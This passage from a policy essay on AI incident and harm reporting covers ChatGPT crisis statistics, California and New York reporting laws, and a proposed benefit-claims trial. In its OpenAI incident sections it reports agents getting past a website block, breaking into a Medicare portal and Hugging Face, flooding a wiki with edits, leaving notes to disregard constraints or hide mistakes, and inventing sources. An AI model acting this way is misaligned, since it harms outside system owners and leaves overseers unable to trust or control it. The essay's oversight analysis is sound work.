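A share of 0.15 percent would be 750,000 people a week, based on the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had reported earlier in 2025. The three groups overlap, so their shares cannot be added together. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

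OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve. Because such conversations are so rare, its detector's false alarms may outnumber the real cases it finds, and OpenAI did not publish the error rates outsiders would need to correct for them. The definition of a bad reply is also uncertain. Clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from coin tosses.

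The figures for users and messages describe the people who use ChatGPT, not the harm it causes them. An overseer would want to know how often the model replied badly to someone in crisis, but OpenAI gives only the relative improvement for real use. A fall from 10 percent to 3.5 percent is a 65 percent reduction, and so is a fall from 1 percent to 0.35 percent. In a million such conversations, the first would leave 35,000 bad replies and the second 3,500.

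For two of the three signs, the hard tests suggested a larger improvement than OpenAI found in real use. This gap doesn't mean the tests were faulty, because OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled poorly and cautions in its technical documentation that their error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. But anyone who saw only the test results would have expected bad replies to people with signs of psychosis to fall by nearly nine-tenths, while OpenAI estimated that they fell by about two-thirds in real use.

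### California's count of crisis referrals

California will soon require some figures of this kind. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service. A general-purpose assistant could arguably qualify, since many people use one for companionship as well as work.

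The law requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 1, 2027, each operator must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that gives the number of referrals it issued in the previous calendar year and describes its procedures for handling such conversations. The office will publish data from the reports. If operators file the first reports that July, a referral from January 2026 will be about eighteen months old.

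A count of referrals is hard to interpret because a high number may mean that the software is good at detecting people in danger. If one platform reports 40,000 referrals and another reports 4,000, the second may have fewer users or less troubled ones, or its software may miss most people in danger. An operator whose detector broke would report fewer referrals, and a reader might mistake the drop for an improvement.

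The count would be much more useful if operators also reported the number of users and an estimate of how many conversations called for a referral, based on a random sample read by trained people. If the first platform had 50,000 such conversations and the second had 40,000, their referral rates would be 80 percent and 10 percent. But under the law the report "shall include only" the listed items, so an operator would have to publish these figures separately. Operators must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but the Daily Journal points out that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable. Two operators with identical conversations could therefore report different counts.

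### OpenAI's list of agent incidents

Disclosure about agents has instead taken the form of incident reports. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would disclose cases in which its models act against their developers' intentions, and included the first six reports. By October 16, the list had 19 incidents, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most dated from May or June, and the company took months to find or disclose them.

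The case reports explain well how something went wrong. In one case that OpenAI marked as critical, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had blocked its request. The agent questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical, then found a way past the block. A second model, which graded the work, marked some of the resulting answers correct. If grades like these are used in training, they can make such behaviour more likely. OpenAI has since cut off models' access to the live internet during training and evaluation, and it now monitors all of that activity. A table of totals could have shown that agents were entering websites without permission, but not that the grader was marking some of the resulting answers correct.

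The reports contain much less information about how often these incidents happen. One of the first six describes a model that left notes telling itself to disregard its normal constraints. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this happened 27 times, which an OpenAI researcher called relatively infrequent. The rate depends on the number of runs, since 27 cases would be about one in 370 if there were 10,000 runs and about one in 370,000 if there were 10 million. Another model left notes about concealing mistakes "many" times, and a third invented a source on multiple occasions, which OpenAI did not count.

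Without rates, a longer list of incidents can also mislead readers about the trend. If one model entered outside systems without permission 30 times in 3 million runs and its successor did so 60 times in 12 million, the number of incidents would have doubled while the rate halved.

A company that publishes examples of incidents also has a reason to leave out similar ones. From mid-May 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a German-language coding wiki and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to it. In Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company explains that it had not disclosed the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Outside researchers published it. Leaving out similar incidents is defensible when choosing examples for teaching, but nobody can calculate an incident rate from a list that omits them.

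OpenAI could supply some of the missing denominators. It ran a monitor on its internal coding agents for five months, and SecurityBrief New Zealand reports about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in tens of millions of tasks. If there were 30 million tasks, that would be one alert per 30,000 tasks. Many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the agents, so the rate of unprompted misbehaviour that the monitor detected was lower.

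### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent's actions affected the Australian government, and documents released by the country's parliament show that news of the incident spread slowly. The agent, an internal model without the usual safeguards, was researching medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

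The dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
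| September 15 | They confirm the security flaw | 88 |
| September 19 | The news has reached the prime minister's office | 92 |

A law that required notice within 72 hours of discovery would have removed nearly all of the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email, but only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before that record. OpenAI also sent its email to an inbox for tips from the public, so a notification rule should specify whom to contact as well as when.

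The Australian government learned of the breach from OpenAI, the company responsible for it. Services Australia had apparently not noticed the intrusion, whereas the Austin school district had its own video of Waymo's cars passing school buses. OpenAI found the breach by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". In a review on that scale, it could also have counted the runs in which an agent entered an outside system without permission. Australia could then have learned whether its breach was one of three or one of 3,000, and whether newer models did this less often.

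The agent was not a released product, so a reporting duty that began at a model's release would have missed this case and others like it on OpenAI's list. Reporting for agents should begin when the system can act on other people's computers, even before it has customers.

### What the incident laws cover

Two states have passed laws requiring frontier AI developers to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York's final version adopts some of California's key definitions, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

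New York's definition of a "critical safety incident" includes:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

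Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York. Both states require notice to the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The Medicare breach would probably not count, because it killed or injured nobody and nothing in the published account suggests damage near $1 billion or deception of OpenAI. After the wiki incident, Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that US transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". The European code of practice that OpenAI signed is not much better suited to them. It sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but a wiki full of agents fits neither category cleanly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within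 weeks*.

The public will see little of what developers do report. California exempts the individual reports from its public records law and will instead publish an anonymised summary each year. The first is due on January 1, 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first summary is due in January 2028. Neither state requires developers to report how much people use their models, so a summary with no incidents could mean that the models were safe, that few people used them for anything risky, or that the developers' monitoring was poor.

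The high threshold is reasonable for reports due within 72 hours, since officials could not respond urgently to every agent that ignored an instruction. But a rate would be most informative for smaller incidents, because there are enough of them to count. New York could require reports of these without a new statute, as the RAISE Act lets the state's new oversight office add reporting requirements by regulation. The office will also receive confidential quarterly summaries of how large developers assess catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

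### Pooling complaints and searching conversations

Users can sometimes supply evidence that the company does not. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes collecting users' reports of their own experiences and analysing them together. It argues that many existing reporting systems have had little effect because they deal with each complaint separately. If a 75-year-old man complains that a chatbot told him to double his dose of a heart drug, the company may correct only that answer. Forty similar complaints, all from people over 70, would suggest a fault in how the model handles older patients.

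*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), by Jessica Dai and colleagues, turns this idea into a statistical test. As each complaint arrives, the test compares every group's share of complaints with its share of users. It raises an alarm once the excess is too large to be chance, using a stricter threshold because it checks many groups repeatedly. Suppose people over 70 are 10 percent of users but make 18 of the first 60 complaints. Chance would produce about six, and 18 is more than five standard errors above that. Dai and colleagues tried the method on mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, where it identified groups already known to suffer more harm using only part of the data.

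The test works only if people in different groups are about equally likely to complain when something goes wrong, or if the analyst knows how much they differ. If older users are three times as likely to complain, they would file about 18 of 60 complaints even if the system treated everyone alike. The test also requires each group's share of users, which usually only the deployer knows, so a public complaints database would still need some mandatory reporting to supplement it.

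Trends in public complaints can easily mislead. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 698 incidents of scheming by AI systems in more than 180,000 transcripts shared on X, according to OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*. The number rose 4.9-fold in six months. Agents may have become worse, but more people may also have been using them and posting about the results.

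Deployers can look for harm without waiting for complaints. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to read conversations, infer from users' reactions when the assistant has done something wrong, and diagnose the problem. This method can find failures that nobody thought to test for, but it will work less well when users are content with a bad answer, as many were with the flattery of the GPT-4o update in 2025.

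Software that reads conversations can also protect privacy if it releases only totals. Two common safeguards are to suppress any group with fewer than, say, 50 people and to add a small random number to each published count. In differential privacy, the strictest version of the second method, this noise is large enough that nobody can tell with confidence whether any one person is in the data. If each person can change a count by at most one, a typical setting (ε = 0.5) adds noise with a standard deviation of about 2.8. That hardly affects a count of 900 but makes a count of three useless. Noisy totals are therefore suitable for tracking common harms, but someone with confidential access has to study the rare ones.

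### A trial rule for benefit claims

Regulators could learn more from a trial with one deployer than from a broad law for every chatbot. Imagine a state agency that receives 100,000 claims for unemployment benefit a year. Its AI system reads each claim, asks for missing documents and recommends a decision. Staff make some of the decisions themselves and let the system make others. For two years, the agency would follow these rules:

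| Part of the rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Unit of decision | One row for each action that grants, refuses, cuts, suspends or closes a claim, linked by a claim number |
| Denominator | Every claim that a person starts, including those they abandon |
| Role of the system | Its recommendation, the final decision, and whether a person made or changed it |
| Group data | Age band, sex, race, disability and first language, or the reason an answer is missing |
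| Appeals and reversals | Date, result, and whether the claimant supplied new evidence |
| Model version | A code for the model, instructions and cut-offs in use that day |
| Publication | Totals within 30 days of the end of each quarter |
| Record-level access | Full rows for vetted researchers in a secure facility |
| Random checks | A regulator, not the agency, chooses the records |

The unit has to include closed claims because the agency could otherwise leave out a refusal by recording it as an "incomplete" claim. Recording abandoned claims addresses a weakness of HMDA, which misses people whom lenders discourage from applying. If the agency's chatbot tells someone they probably do not qualify and they leave, the register should still have a row for them. The register cannot include people who never identify themselves, so the agency should also publish the number of anonymous enquiries.

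Claimants would answer the questions about race and disability on a separate form, which neither the system nor the staff deciding the claim could see. They could decline to answer, but the register would distinguish people who declined from people who were never asked. Bank of America loan officers reported that mortgage applicants had declined to answer when the officers had never asked them.

Appeals are the closest thing to a record of mistakes, but they cover only people who appeal. Suppose the agency refuses 20,000 claims, 2,000 people appeal and 1,000 win. The 50 percent success rate can't be applied to all refusals, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. There may also be more than 1,000 mistakes, because some people who were wrongly refused may not have appealed. The trial would therefore have independent caseworkers review 500 randomly chosen refusals that nobody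 had appealed. If they found 50 errors, the estimated error rate would be 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 7.4 to 12.6 percent. Across the 18,000 unappealed refusals, that means roughly 1,800 people wrongly refused, with a range of about 1,300 to 2,300. Appeals would have revealed little more than a third of the estimated 2,800 wrongful refusals. Caseworkers should also review a sample of approvals, because otherwise the agency could lower its measured error rate by approving claims it should refuse.

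Version codes help establish causes. If refusals rise from 20 percent of 10,000 decisions before an update to 22 percent of 10,000 after it, the increase is about 3.5 times its standard error. Chance is an unlikely explanation, but a factory closure that changed who was claiming could still be responsible. To rule that out, the agency could send a random half of new claims to the old version for the first month. Both versions would receive the same mix of claimants, so a lasting gap between them would have to come from the update.

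Researchers with access to the rows could then study what the published totals do not show, such as whether the update mainly affected people whose first language was not English. They would work inside the secure facility, whose staff would check their results for identifying details before release.

The random checks would compare rows with the underlying evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) identifies three kinds of information that help explain an incident: activity logs, documentation of and access to the system, and details of the tools the agent used. It recommends which parts of this information developers and deployers should keep for investigators. The agency would keep those parts at least until the deadline for appeals had passed. If 2 percent of the register were wrong, a check of 400 rows would find about eight false ones. It would not find claims that the agency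 had left out, so the regulator should also start from an independent list, such as calls to the agency's phone line, and look for the matching rows.

Since HMDA data often went unused, the rule should also specify when someone must respond. For example, the agency might have to publish a written explanation within 60 days if the reviewed sample had an error rate above 10 percent, or if one group's refusal rate exceeded another's by a statistically significant 5 points for two quarters in a row. The rule would impose no automatic penalty, because a raw gap may have an innocent explanation. Before the trial starts, the agency should list every problem it already knows about from its development audit and complaints, so that an evaluator can later identify the problems found only through the new data.

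### Who reports when the developer is another company

The agency would file the report even if it had bought the system from a developer, because it knows who claimed, what happened to them and whether staff overruled the software. The developer may know none of this. The developer would have to supply the version codes, announce every change in advance and keep any logs held on its own computers. The agency's contract should include these terms, but the rule should also bind the developer directly, because a small agency may have little power over a large supplier. Barcelona's employment agency, for example, could not examine the inner workings of its supplier's platform.

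Each filing would also name the developer and the model, much as mortgage lenders name their automated underwriting system. If 30 agencies used the same model and each found three unexplained refusals of people with hyphenated surnames, the agencies might not notice a pattern individually. A regulator that pooled the reports would see 90 cases and could ask the developer about them.

For a consumer chatbot such as ChatGPT, the developer and the deployer are usually the same company, so the reporting duties don't need to be divided. Agents that act on the open internet need an additional rule, because the person harmed may have no relationship with either company. If an agent enters an outside system without permission, whoever runs the agent should have to notify the system's owner and include the event in their reported totals.

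### Objections on privacy, cost and trade secrets

Benefit claims contain details of people's health, income and families, and the trial would add their race and first language. The agency already holds most of this, and the published totals would leave out small groups. For most questions, researchers would need only the fields in the register, not the text of conversations. Some risk would remain, because even a secure facility can have a leak or a dishonest visitor. Claimants may also worry that another part of government will use their answers against them, and if many refuse to answer, the group data will be poor. The law creating the trial should therefore forbid any use of the data to investigate individual claimants.

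The cost of reporting depends heavily on the agency's size. At the $7 per application that the CFPB estimated for a large mortgage lender, reporting on 100,000 claims would cost $700,000 a year. An agency whose software already logged its decisions might pay less, but start-up costs would be extra, as they were for lenders. Reviewing 500 refusals, at three hours each and $60 an hour, would add $90,000. A small agency would have the same set-up work but far fewer claims to spread it over, so there is good reason to begin with a large one.

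Developers may object that detailed records would expose trade secrets. Totals of refusals and appeals reveal very little about how a model works, but a competitor with full rows for 100,000 claims, including the system's recommendation on each, could train a rough copy of the system. This is a reason to keep the rows in a secure facility and exclude researchers who work for competitors. The model version needs less protection than developers tend to claim. Carmakers can ask NHTSA to withhold it from the public crash file, but a neutral label such as "version 7" would show readers when the system changed without revealing anything about its design.

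Some officials may also fear that published data would teach people how to cheat. This concern is stronger for fraud detection than for eligibility, since claimants are entitled to know the rules on who qualifies. The agency could withhold the signals that trigger a fraud check and still publish how many people it investigated, how many it cleared and how long they waited for their money.
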